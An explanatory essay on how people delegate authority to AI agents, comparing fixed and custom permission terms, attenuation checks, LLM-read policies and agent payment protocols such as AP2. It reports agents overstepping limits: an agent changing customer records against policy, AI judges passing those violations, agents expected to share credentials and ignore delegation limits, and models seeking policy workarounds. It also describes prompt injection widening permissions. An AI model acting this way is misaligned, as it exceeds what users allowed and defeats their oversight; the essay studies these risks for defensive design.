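Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. Cedar has no token of its own, so the agent can't add a condition to a token and pass it on, as it could with a macaroon. Someone who is allowed to edit the hotel's policies has to write the 300-euro limit. But the hotel can declare in advance which fields exist and use software to find policies that misuse them.

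### What should a checker do with an unknown condition?

Suppose the hotel's software encounters a condition about noise that nobody has programmed it to handle. Refusing is safe, but the traveller loses the room and the hotel loses a sale. Ignoring the condition widens the agent's authority.

A hotel can profit from ignoring conditions it doesn't understand, unless the law or a contract makes it pay for the resulting mistakes. Suppose it receives 100 grants with such conditions, and each booking would earn it 30 euros. If it ignores the conditions and accepts every booking, 20 guests end up with a room they had ruled out, and each is 200 euros worse off. The hotel earns 3,000 euros, while those guests lose 4,000 euros in total.

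Software can safely ignore an unknown term that gives the agent a power, because the agent only ends up with less authority. If a grant allows the agent to book a room and reserve a "hammam slot", a hotel that doesn't know the second term can still book the room. But ignoring an unknown restriction would give the agent more authority than the grant allows. A good format therefore has to mark each term as a power or a restriction in a way that software can recognize even when it doesn't know the term.

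Macaroons, Rich Authorization Requests and website certificates each have a way to stop a checker from ignoring a term it doesn't recognise. Everything that a holder adds to a macaroon is a restriction, so the service that receives it, such as a hotel, has to confirm every condition. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, the service first collects the conditions it can confirm for the request, then rejects the macaroon if it contains any others. An unfamiliar field in a Rich Authorization Request could either add or restrict powers, so Lodderstedt and colleagues require the server to refuse any object with an unknown type or field. Issuers of website certificates can mark an extra field as "critical", and software must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical field.

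Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, for instance by mentioning a field that the request lacks. This is harmless for a `permit`, but if the policy is a `forbid`, Cedar may allow a request that somebody meant to block. Checking policies beforehand against the list of declared fields prevents most of these errors, which is another reason to have such a list.

New terms can also change what old grants allow. Birgisson and colleagues imagine a storage service that at first offers only reading and later adds a "delete" operation. Old macaroons that don't limit the operation would then permit deletion. The researchers suggest refusing "delete" unless a newer macaroon allows it, or writing the service's version into each macaroon. A hotel that starts letting guests transfer bookings to other people would have to take the same care with any grant that covers "all actions on booking 88213".

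If a hotel refuses, it can say which term it didn't understand, so that the agent can ask the traveller for a simpler grant. The sub-agent can't delete the condition itself, because the scheme is designed to prevent that.

### The same limit under two names

Attenuation has an exact meaning. The second grant is acceptable only if the first one allows every request that the second allows. With shared terms, software can check this line by line:

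| Term | Traveller to agent | Agent to sub-agent | Narrower or equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | MAKE-BOOKING | MAKE-BOOKING | Yes |
| Place | This hotel | This hotel | Yes |
| Dates | 19-21 March | 19-21 March | Yes |
| TOTAL-WITH-TAXES | At most EUR 400 | At most EUR 300 | Yes, since 300 ≤ 400 |
| Valid until | 10 March, 18:00 | 10 March, 12:00 | Yes, since noon is earlier |

Suppose a different company issues the second grant and writes `spend_cap: 300`, where `spend_cap` means exactly what the first issuer meant by TOTAL-WITH-TAXES. The software finds no TOTAL-WITH-TAXES in the second grant, so it treats the sub-agent's total as unlimited and rejects the grant, even though it is narrower than the first.

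A programmer might fix this by telling the software to treat the two names as equal. That works until a third company uses `spend_cap` for the price per night before tax. For two nights, its limit of 300 allows a bill of 600 euros plus tax. The software still compares 300 with 400 and approves a grant that widens the sub-agent's authority by at least 200 euros.

Macaroons and Biscuit avoid the comparison because the old conditions stay in force alongside the new ones. Whatever `spend_cap` means, adding it can't raise the traveller's original 400-euro limit. But the hotel has to test both conditions before it can accept a booking. If it doesn't know what `spend_cap` means, it has to refuse, and the traveller may not get the room.

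*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on standards, regulation and technology for agents' identities, and found that this is a general problem. It identified two obstacles to enforcing attenuation along a chain. First, no widely used token format carries a complete delegation chain that outsiders can verify. Second, even where a format can represent the chain, services "lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scope claims across hops", so software can't reliably reject a step that widens authority. The survey reviewed documents and didn't test how often such checks fail, but the reasoning is the same as in the `spend_cap` example.

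Vocabularies can be translated into one another. If 50 issuers each have their own terms, translating between every pair takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 sets of rules, while translating each issuer's terms into one common list takes only 50. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) proposes something similar for formats, with a gateway that converts every kind of credential into one standard structure before checking it. This would put `spend_cap` and TOTAL-WITH-TAXES in the same part of the structure, but somebody would still have to establish that they mean the same thing, by agreement or perhaps by having a language model read the definitions.

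Restrictions can also be lost when a system turns a user's permission into a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a review of recent research, gives an example in which a user lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that contains only the permission "may send mail". The mail service confirms that the credential's signature is valid, and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Further checks at the mail service could not recover the missing limits.

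### How hard can checking become?

Deciding whether one grant is narrower than another is often much harder than deciding whether a grant allows a particular booking at 280 euros, because the comparison must cover every booking that anyone might request.

In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied a related problem. They described a computer's permissions as a table, with a row for each user, a column for each file, and the user's rights in the cells. Commands could change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, or by creating new users and files. The researchers asked whether a given right could ever leak into a cell that didn't already contain it. They proved that no program can answer this correctly for every set of commands, because the table can imitate any computer, and a leak can stand for that computer finishing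 its calculation. However, if each command makes only one change to the table, a program can always find the answer.

Predicting everything that might follow from the commands is hard, even though reading one cell of the table is easy. Attenuation removes much of this difficulty for a single chain, because nobody in the chain can get more authority than the traveller first gave. But an agent that combines grants from several people may still end up with a mix of powers that none of them foresaw.

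Matt Blaze, Joan Feigenbaum and Martin Strauss showed in 1998 that even one request can be hard to check if credentials are expressive enough. They studied PolicyMaker, a system in which policies and credentials could be small programs that could use each other's results. To decide whether a set of credentials proved that a request complied with the policy, the checker might have to run them repeatedly and in many different orders. The researchers proved that no program can make this decision correctly in every case. The problem was still NP-hard under several natural restrictions, so nobody knows a method that stays efficient on all large cases.

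There is also a restricted version that is efficient to check and covers many practical uses. Each credential has limits on its running time and output, can make statements only in its own issuer's name, and never changes a yes to a no when given more evidence. The last requirement rules out a condition like "unless the traveller has cancelled", so the system would have to handle revocation separately.

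Later designers mostly chose restricted languages from the start. The table compares four levels of freedom.

| How people write grants | Evaluating one request | Comparing two grants |
|---|---|---|
| Listed actions with numerical limits | One pass through the list | One pass through the list |
| Cedar policies | Always finishes, usually very fast | Software can decide, though some cases are slow |
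| Basic Datalog rules | Always finishes | Impossible in general if rules can refer back to themselves |
| Arbitrary programs | May never finish | Impossible in general |

Deciding one request can be much easier than comparing two policies, as Datalog shows. A basic Datalog program can derive only a limited number of facts, so it always reaches an answer about one request, but no method can compare every pair of such programs. Cedar's designers left out loops and recursion partly so that software could compare policies. An analyser turns two policies into a logical formula, and a solver then either proves that the second is narrower or produces a request that shows it isn't.

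Zhou and Zhang apply the same idea to a whole system. Everything the credentials and tools allow, once described in the policy's terms, must fall within what the policy allows. They note that software can check this only if both the policy and the descriptions use a suitably limited language, such as Datalog or conditions with a finite number of possible values. For Datalog, the result in the table means either the rules need further limits or the tools' possible effects must be few enough to list.

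A checker may also have to find the evidence. Birgisson and colleagues point out that under SPKI/SDSI, an older scheme for delegating authority through certificates, the time needed to find a valid chain can grow with the cube of the number of stored certificates, so doubling the collection could make the search eight times as long. A hotel can avoid this search by requiring the agent to present the complete chain, which is much easier to check than to find.

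These results concern the worst cases, so custom grants can still be practical. A limit of 300 euros, for example, is easy to check in any of these languages. But a vocabulary's designers have to restrict its grammar as well as its words, because grants written with a closed list of terms could be hard to compare if people could combine the terms into arbitrary programs. Comparison can still be easy when people are free to add terms, if each new term is just a number with a maximum.

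### Who decides which scope is narrower?

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, try to standardise the ways in which people delegate while leaving the subject matter open. They distinguish six types of delegation, which the traveller might use as follows:

- **Full:** the agent may do anything with her bookings that she could do herself.
- **Scoped:** it may only make bookings, or only deal with booking 88213.
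- **Conditional:** it may act only while running on a secure device.
- **Depth-bounded:** it may pass the job on once, but the sub-agent may not pass it on again.
- **Temporal:** its authority ends at 18:00 on 10 March.
- **Group:** it may book only if two of the three people sharing the trip agree.

Hotels could learn these six types once and recognise them in every grant. Like the classes of property right that Hansmann and Kraakman described, the types have a standard outline, and people write the contents themselves. Some contents are easy to compare, since a smaller depth or an earlier time is always narrower. But Ibrahim and Li say that attenuating actions and resources requires an agreed ordering, which each field of activity has to supply. For example, a program cannot determine from the word "modify" alone whether it includes "cancel".

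A custom scheme can derive part of its ordering of permissions from how resources are nested. In one system, documents belong to folders and folders belong to workspaces, so permission for a folder is narrower than permission for its workspace. An agent may open a document only if it is both working in the right part of the organisation and connected by a chain of delegations to a person who may open the document. When a delegation in the chain expires, the agent loses access. A hotel chain could arrange its brands, hotels and rooms the same way.

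Ibrahim and Li assume that everyone can consult one central, trusted record of these relationships. That suits a company that runs its own agents, but the hotel can't consult a record of the traveller's delegations, and she is unlikely to want to give every hotel in Lisbon a copy.

Even a perfect ordering wouldn't catch every excess. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that engages two sub-agents and lets each buy one. Both delegations pass the attenuation test, but the sub-agents together buy two items. The traveller could likewise end up with rooms at two hotels, though neither hotel did anything wrong. The remedy, which Blackburn and colleagues use for payment limits, is to reserve the single permitted booking for one sub-agent before it acts. Retrying after a network failure causes a similar problem. Ordinary software resends the same request with the same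 reference number, so the hotel can recognise it, but an AI agent may change its plan and send a different request for the same purpose.

### The case for letting authority travel

Some security researchers think the greater danger is making delegation too rigid. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, starts from how people share things offline. It adopts the researcher Marc Stiegler's list of what people can do when they share: hand over access without delay, hand over only part of it, let the recipient pass it on, combine permissions from different sources, take a permission back, hold someone responsible for its use, and do all this between organisations that don't trust each other.

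Online systems often support only a few of these. In one of the draft's examples, a nightclub admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member can lend a friend the code, but can't withdraw it without changing the code for both of them, and the club can't tell which of them came in. Bucci and colleagues would have the club ask for proof that the entry is authorised, rather than proof of identity. A chain of delegations can provide this. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, the club can check each link. If Dave misbehaves, Alice needs to know only that he got in through Bob, who can raise the problem with Carol.

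Karp, in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, objects in particular to rules that forbid further delegation or limit its depth. A limit of three links may work until one company adds a security check that needs a fourth. Such limits can also make people less careful. Suppose someone at the end of the chain can read and update a database, and wants a program they only half trust to read it. They can't give the program read-only permission, because that would exceed the depth limit. They may instead lend it their own credentials, which would also let it update the database in their name. Karp prefers a request not to delegate, which people can override if they give a reason, with a log of the exceptions.

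This is a strong argument against depth limits as a general precaution. A hotel has little reason to care whether a booking came through one agent or four, as long as the limits still applied. But Karp bases the argument on years of consulting rather than measurements, and it fits human colleagues better than software. An employee who wants to keep her job will think before overriding a polite request, but Bucci and colleagues themselves expect AI agents to ignore restrictions on delegation and share credentials. A patient may also have good reason to insist that her medical records go no further than one agent, even if that is inconvenient.

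The argument is also about how authority passes from one agent to another, which doesn't require anyone to invent their own terms. The traveller's agent could pass MAKE-BOOKING through ten sub-agents, each with a lower limit and a separate way to withdraw it, using only a closed vocabulary. Vocabulary matters most in the last item on Stiegler's list, dealings between organisations that don't trust each other. Bucci and colleagues accept that a company can't be expected to understand the policies of firms it has no direct relationship with. They compare this to requiring a programmer who uses one function to know the details of every other function it relies on.

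They see two solutions, both of which limit each issuer's freedom. One is a global standard, which they expect to be slow and political because companies will push for features that favour them. The other is a federation, such as the firms in one supply chain, whose members write their internal policies however they like but agree on a common policy for dealing with each other. A group of hotels and travel agents could do that fairly soon. The traveller's agent would then have few problems within the group, but would still face unfamiliar terms whenever the best room was at a hotel outside it.

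## Could AI readers make custom permissions cheap to check?

A hotel that receives a grant with an unfamiliar term, such as "as quiet as the one I am giving up", could have a language model read it in about a second. The main argument for a closed vocabulary is that unfamiliar terms take a lot of work to check. If models remove most of that work, the argument may no longer hold.

Merrill and Smith predicted this kind of change in 2000. In their model, a land register makes every form of property easier to check, so some forms whose burden used to outweigh their benefits become worth adding. English reformers in the nineteenth century saw both registration and a shorter list of rights as ways to make land sales faster and less expensive. The law of secured loans had already changed in this way before 2000. Once lenders could give notice by filing in a public register, lawmakers relaxed strict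 limits on the kinds of security a lender could take.

A language model might have a larger effect than a register because it can also read the claims. A register helps a buyer find a claim, but somebody still has to read it. Merrill and Smith relied on this point when they rejected Epstein's proposal to allow any right that owners record.

However, reading is only one of three costs that an unusual term creates:

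- **Reading:** working out what the words probably mean.
- **Agreement:** making sure that the other side understands them the same way.
- **Proof:** being able to show later what both sides agreed.

In the invented figures for property forms, a fourth form saved people 15 but added 40 in checking and administration costs. Suppose reading accounts for 20 of the 40, agreement for 15 and proof for 5. Eliminating the cost of reading would still leave 20, which is more than the 15 saved. If reading accounted for 30 of the 40, eliminating its cost would leave 10, and the form would be worth adding.

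### How cheap and accurate is the reading?

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) turned 714 sentences about who may do what in a computer system into formal rules. An open-weight model filled in a fixed template for each sentence, and an ordinary program converted the templates into a policy. This took about 20 minutes on one local server, or less than two seconds a sentence.

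The rules matched the meaning of 95.7% of the sentences, which left 31 errors. To find them, the system translated each rule back into English and asked a model whether the original sentence stated it. This step and a few simple automatic checks sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

These rates allow a rough estimate for the hotel. Suppose reading each custom condition costs 2 euros in staff time or one cent with a model, staff never make mistakes, and each misreading costs 200 euros.

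| Who reads the condition | Reading cost | Average loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | €2.00 | €0 | €2.00 |
| Model alone | €0.01 | €8.68 | €8.69 |
| Model, with staff reading the flagged 10.5% | €0.22 | €1.40 | €1.62 |

Using the model alone is cheaper than using staff only if a misreading costs less than about 46 euros. If staff read the flagged cases, using the model is cheaper up to about 254 euros per misreading. Real grants could produce more errors, because Habib and colleagues used sentences from software documents, not conditions that travellers had written in a hurry.

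In the same experiment, the model could record a condition such as "after registration closes", but the system that enforced the finished policy could not express conditions. Habib and colleagues therefore stored them as comments, and also tested a stricter version that denied any permission with a condition attached. Similarly, a hotel's model may interpret "quiet" correctly, but the reservation system still needs a way to record it.

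*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested how well models turn help-desk requests into policy changes. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9% depending on the model, and fell as requests were worded more abstractly. Several models were nearly perfect on simple requests that needed no context. The test included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, to write policies in the Cedar language for 200 written requirements, each of which already had a correct policy. The policies that the model wrote directly allowed exactly the right requests in 66% of cases. The researchers' own system raised this to 89%. It splits the requirements into small statements, has a person or another model approve each one, and calculates from them what the policy must allow and refuse. A solver then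 checks the finished policy against those limits.

A solver can prove that a policy matches the limits a reviewer approved, but not that those limits are right. All 19 wrong policies that the system completed had passed the solver's check because their limits were wrong. In 16 of them, the limits required the policy to allow something it should have refused.

### Vague words and missing facts

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, asking in each whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. Moving a thumbnail to the bin seems to fall within that instruction, but deleting it permanently may not.

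The models agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. The annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, and each agreed with the other two about three-quarters of the time, so the best model did nearly as well as a person. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that settled the answer, they scored between 97.3% and 100%. Their few mistakes under ordinary written policies were unnecessary questions to the user. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and several already have successors, but better models can't resolve the annotators' disagreements.

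Im (2026) found in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that a model can also be consistently wrong. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations and asked an AI judge whether the agent had handled each one correctly. The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%.

In a sample of 120 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a customer's record when the policy forbade it. The judge, which used the now outdated GPT-4.1-mini, passed all 11, even when given the policy. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly.

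A simple rule that used no AI also caught all 11. It compared whether the task called for a change to the record with whether the record had changed. Somebody has to specify for each task whether it calls for a change, and a listed term such as MAKE-BOOKING roughly does that for a hotel.

Sometimes a permission is clearly worded, but the AI reading it lacks the facts needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that the user has approved and that look proper, but that break a company's policy because of something the agent can't see. For the traveller's quiet room, the hotel's model would need information about how noisy both rooms are, which the grant can't provide.

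The hotel also knows little about the traveller. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent share data. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, but only 66.9% of the time without the user's past decisions. A hotel where she has never stayed does not have that history, though her own agent may.

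### Do two readers reach the same answer?

The hotel's model and the traveller's agent may disagree about her grant even if both read it carefully. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 places where the written policies for the airline and retail parts of a common agent benchmark support more than one reading. For example, the airline's customers may not change a basic economy flight but may upgrade their cabin, so it is unclear whether they can upgrade first and then change the flight.

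Three models, all now superseded, tended to handle such gaps differently. Kimi K2 usually refused the workaround, GPT-5 was the most likely to look for one, and Mistral Large 3 was the least consistent. The models succeeded 37% of the time on the seven airline tasks that depended on ambiguous text, compared with 51% on the rest. A later version of the benchmark resolved the upgrade question in opposite ways for two customers and left the policy unchanged. Cao points out that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled the question for everybody.

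The retail policy also had gaps, but they caused no trouble. Once an agent changed an order, the shop's software gave it a new status and blocked further changes, so agents could not act on different readings of the policy. The software could enforce this because the shop's rules were simple.

If every hotel and every agent used the same model, they would probably disagree less. But a model's answer can also depend on how a program presents the question. Pochampally's tests presented the same decision in five equivalent ways, and how often one model chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the steadiest model. Two copies of one model could also misread a permission in the same way and agree on something the traveller never meant.

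Proving what she agreed to is a separate problem. If she complains about the tram line in June, the hotel can produce her signed words and a record of how its model interpreted them in March. The record shows that the hotel acted in good faith, but not that she shared its interpretation. Running the model again won't help much, because the hotel may have replaced it by then.

South and colleagues suggest a remedy for agents that talk to each other in ordinary language. In their example, a project manager's agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes the limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a structured version that allows read-only access to just two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves this version, and the system logs it. The hotel could do the same by replying "room 214, courtyard side, 380 euros with taxes" and waiting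 for a yes. This makes it much easier to agree on terms and prove what was agreed, but it does so by replacing the custom words with precise terms before anyone relies on them.

### When the writer gains from a misreading

A hotel's model reads text written by someone who may benefit if the model misreads it. Average error rates are of little use here because, even if honest travellers' odd phrases confuse the model only once in a hundred times, a dishonest sender can look for a phrase that works and use it every time.

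The text may also contain instructions aimed at the model. South and colleagues warn that such an attack could make a model write or accept a broader permission than the user intended. A valid signature doesn't prevent this, because it only shows who signed the text. The traveller's agent faces the same danger when it reads the hotel's terms.

A program that only compares 380 with 400 can't follow instructions hidden in a grant. South and colleagues therefore want structured limits to apply whatever a model concludes. If someone tricks the hotel's model into calling a noisy room quiet, ordinary software can still stop the price from exceeding 400 euros.

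Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, compared telling a model about a limit with enforcing it. They tried to get nine model configurations to reveal protected names from a trade document. The names appeared in 56 of 219 answers when only an instruction protected them, mostly from one small open model, and in none when software removed them before the model saw the document. But the software could remove only labelled fields. In a separate test, it missed the protected value in all seven cases where the value appeared elsewhere, such as in free text.

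### Who approves a translation?

Lee and Lee mainly study a different problem, which arises in dataspaces, where companies share data under agreements that software enforces. Each company labels its records in its own way, so an AI agent may draft a mapping from the company's labels to a shared vocabulary. Researchers usually test whether such a mapping is accurate, but Lee and Lee ask who may put it into force. They found no step for this in the four systems they inspected that generate policies or mappings.

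They show why this matters using the example of a certificate that accompanies exported goods. The agreement requires software to hide any field in the "identity" class, which includes the name of the company receiving the goods. If an agent's mapping moves the name to the "public trade facts" class, the software stops hiding it, even though the wording of the agreement hasn't changed.

Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to a sample agreement and its classifications. Six of the edits only moved a field to a less protected class, and all six changed what the software would allow. A checker that looked for changes in the policy text flagged none of these six.

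The `spend_cap` limit carries the same risk. A model could read a company's definition and draft a translation into TOTAL-WITH-TAXES within seconds. If the hotel installed a translation that didn't account for `spend_cap` being a price per night before tax, it would misread every later grant from that company, even though each grant would look normal.

Lee and Lee propose that an agent may draft a mapping, but only a person may publish it. The approval applies to one exact draft, so any later change invalidates the approval. In their simulations, a central team needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 companies, depending mainly on how many drafts the companies submitted. They did not test whether reviewers would notice a harmful change that looked like a corrected label.

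For hotels, this favours translations that people review once and many hotels reuse. With a common list, each issuer's vocabulary needs only one translation, so people can manage to read them all. If each hotel's model made a new translation for every booking, there would be too many to review.

### Drafting in listed terms

A model can also draft the grant in listed terms for the traveller to confirm before it goes to any stranger. South and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, and the later experiments suggest how to make the confirmation more useful.

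Suppose she asks her agent to move her stay a week later, spend no more than 400 euros, and find a room as quiet as the old one. The model might show her this draft, assuming that the list has a term for exchanging bookings:

```
EXCHANGE-BOOKING   booking 88213, to 19-21 March
                   new total with taxes up to EUR 400
                   exchange fee up to EUR 50
valid until        10 March, 18:00

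added by model     the EUR 50 fee
left out           quiet room (no listed term)
in plain words     you could pay up to EUR 450
```

The last line reveals a mistake that the traveller could easily miss in the terms above it. She meant 400 euros in all, but the draft allows 450. Habib and colleagues' check similarly turns the formal rule back into English. The line about the fee follows Vatsa and colleagues, whose system prompts the reviewer to answer certain questions that the requirements leave open. Only the first four lines would go to the hotel. The traveller could keep the request for a quiet room as a private instruction to her agent, or decide that she wants to see the room first.

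People stop reading permission requests if they have to confirm too many. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems, plus five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents tended either to ask the user constantly or to let an AI system decide, with little explanation. Wu and colleagues' predictions could reduce the number of questions. Their model's confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but an error rate of about one in 18 is too high for non-refundable bookings.

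The wording of the agent's question also affects how it responds to a plain "yes". In Pochampally's experiments, the agent went ahead in 117 of 120 cases (97.5%) when it had asked only for permission, but in 75% of cases when it had also asked for information. The traveller's agent should therefore find out which dates she wants before it asks her to approve the grant.

With this arrangement, one model interprets her words once, while she is there to correct it, and every hotel receives terms it already knows. A model that helps with drafting can also reduce the benefit of adding another form, which is the other side of Merrill and Smith's trade-off. Royal Whiton's will failed because he didn't know which standard pieces to combine, and a model could have suggested them. In the invented figures, if a model can build most of what people want from the first three forms, the fourth may save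 only 5 instead of 15. Better AI doesn't necessarily call for a longer list, because easier reading raises the best number of forms while easier drafting lowers it.

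## Which shared permission forms are being built for AI agents?

A model can draft a permission from a standard list of terms only if someone has written the list. Most lists so far cover shopping, where a mistake costs money and a few card networks connect millions of buyers and sellers. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in 2026, defines ten limits that a user can put on an agent's purchases.

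### One purchase through AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls a signed grant a *mandate* and defines two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the shop. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. It goes to the user's wallet (the service that holds the card details), the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network. A mandate is *open* while it contains only limits, and *closed* once it approves one exact order.

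The documentation includes a sample purchase of gold trainers. Simplified, the user approves these two open mandates:

```
CHECKOUT MANDATE    for the shop
  items             1 x SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's 9
  shops             Demo Merchant

PAYMENT MANDATE     for the wallet, card network and processor
  amount            USD 0 to 20000 (in cents)
  payees            Demo Merchant
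  reference         only for the checkout mandate above

both                usable only with this agent's key, for one hour
```

The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The user reads the limits on a screen that no AI controls and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Her device or the agent's supplier signs both mandates, and she can leave.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes, the price of 199 dollars and the returns policy.
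3. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. One approves that exact checkout, and the other approves a payment of 199 dollars from a particular card.
4. The wallet compares the payment with the user's limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the order with the checkout limits and starts the payment. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
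6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt. If they refuse, the receipt contains an error code.

The shop has to confirm that the signatures lead back to somebody it trusts, that the agent approved the latest version of the checkout, and that the shop is on the user's list. The basket also has to match the permission exactly, so an agent allowed to buy one pair of shoes can't add socks.

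AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary software, not a language model, must therefore do all the checking. A planted message might still make the agent choose a worse pair of shoes from the user's list, but it could not make the agent spend 300 dollars.

Splitting the grant in two also protects the user's bargaining position, because the shop doesn't normally need to see the payment mandate, which contains her spending limit. If she has approved three shops, the agent shows each one only that shop's name. This protection is weaker when a shop processes its own payments, because it then has to check the payment mandate too.

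In the sample, the agent's supplier signs the open mandates, so the shop has to decide which suppliers to trust. AP2 also allows an outside issuer, such as a bank, to give the user a credential that works with any number of agents. This helps when a hotel doesn't know the supplier of her agent but does know her bank.

### What do the ten limits leave out?

Two of the ten limits apply to the checkout. They set which shops the agent may use and which items it may buy. The other eight apply to the payment. They cover the amount of each payment, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, the payees, the cards or accounts, the services that start bank payments, the payment dates, and the link to a checkout mandate.

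AP2 could express only part of the traveller's request to move her hotel stay. She could name the hotel and cap the payment at 400 euros. But the date limit applies to the day of payment, not the nights of the stay, so she could specify the nights only if the hotel included 19-21 March in its code for the room. None of the ten limits covers cancelling a booking or requires a purchase to be refundable. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also leaves delegation between shopping agents for later, so her agent couldn't yet pass the job to a specialist hotel agent under a standard rule.

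She might still get her quiet room. The limit on items accepts a list of alternatives, so her agent could study the floor plan and ask her to approve rooms 212, 214 and 216, which face the courtyard. The hotel's software would only need to compare room numbers. This works only if the hotel sells rooms individually and the agent does its research before she signs. If a request doesn't name a specific product, AP2 lets the shop bring the user back to confirm it.

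The first version of AP2 had an "intent mandate" with a field for describing the purchase in plain language, along with optional fields for shops, product codes and refundability. Version 0.2 replaced the intent mandate with the listed limits. Google's designers moved toward fixed terms within about a year, although language models were getting much better at reading free text.

Some of the listed terms still need better definitions. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. The definition of the total budget gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. If the traveller's agent writes a budget of 40000, one wallet might stop it at 400 euros and another at 40,000. The limit on frequency is also ambiguous, because a "monthly" payment must be "sufficiently separated in time" from the last one. If an agent pays rent on 31 January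 and 28 February, the payments are 28 days apart, and two wallets could disagree on whether that counts as a month. These mistakes are easy to correct in a draft, but until they are corrected, wallets that use the same terms could enforce different limits.

### Who may add an eleventh limit?

Anyone can add a limit to AP2. The designer has to give it a unique name, describe its fields and specify how software should test it. To avoid clashes, AP2 recommends starting the name with a web domain the designer controls. A noise-rating company could define a maximum in decibels this way.

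AP2's vocabulary is therefore open, but software must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. It can return the error "unresolved constraint", and the agent can then ask the user to approve the exact purchase herself. This is close to the verification rule that would keep unusual conditions easy for hotels to handle.

The rule also makes new terms slow to become useful. Suppose 60% of wallets, 60% of card networks and 60% of payment processors support a new payment limit, and each decides independently. If a purchase needs all three, the limit works in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of purchases. For every other purchase, the user has to return and approve it. Most users would probably stick to the original ten for some time, so in practice AP2 may work much like a closed vocabulary.

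Outsiders are already proposing additions to a related format, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. *Verifiable Intent — environment Constraint Family* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. It proposes limits that depend on outside circumstances, such as whether a market is open or a digital wallet holds enough money. Each limit names a service that signs a statement about the facts, and can set a maximum age for that statement. This works like the macaroon condition that a third party has to confirm.

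The proposal fixes the common fields and lets others define particular limits. According to Borthwick's disclosure, a patent covers the wallet check but not the rest of the family, so a company might need a licence to check one of the terms in a shared vocabulary. *The verification Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) proposes another family, for checks that an agent must pass before it acts. Both documents are individual drafts and have not been adopted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

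### What do the other payment schemes standardise?

OpenAI and Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, when ChatGPT began offering purchases from American Etsy sellers. It standardises the messages that create, change and complete an order. In the original version, the user confirmed each purchase and the shop received a payment token limited to a maximum amount, one currency, one seller and one checkout, with an expiry time. These limits are close to a closed vocabulary, but they cover only a single payment. The protocol's "cancel" message abandons an unfinished checkout. The traveller needs to cancel a completed booking, so the same word would mislead her agent.

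Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals mainly with identity. An agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a key that Visa has listed. The signature also contains a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can add details that help the shop recognise the customer. A shop can use this information to let Visa's approved agents past its bot defences, but it learns little about what the customer has allowed.

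Mastercard has separate schemes for payment and evidence. Its Agent Pay programme registers agents and gives them card tokens to use on a customer's behalf. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, the evidence format, as open source and planned to build it into Agent Pay. Mastercard maintains the format, and its *Verifiable Intent (VI)* lists it as draft version 0.1.

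Verifiable Intent and AP2, both of which Google helped to write, overlap a good deal. As Borthwick and Msebenzi describe it, Verifiable Intent also has limits on shops, items, payees, amounts, budgets and frequency, but their names begin with "mandate". AP2 calls its payment-amount limit `payment.amount_range`. Software that follows AP2's rule strictly would reject the longer name even if both limits meant the same thing, which is the `spend_cap` problem on a small scale. AP2's own documentation uses both naming styles for one of its limits.

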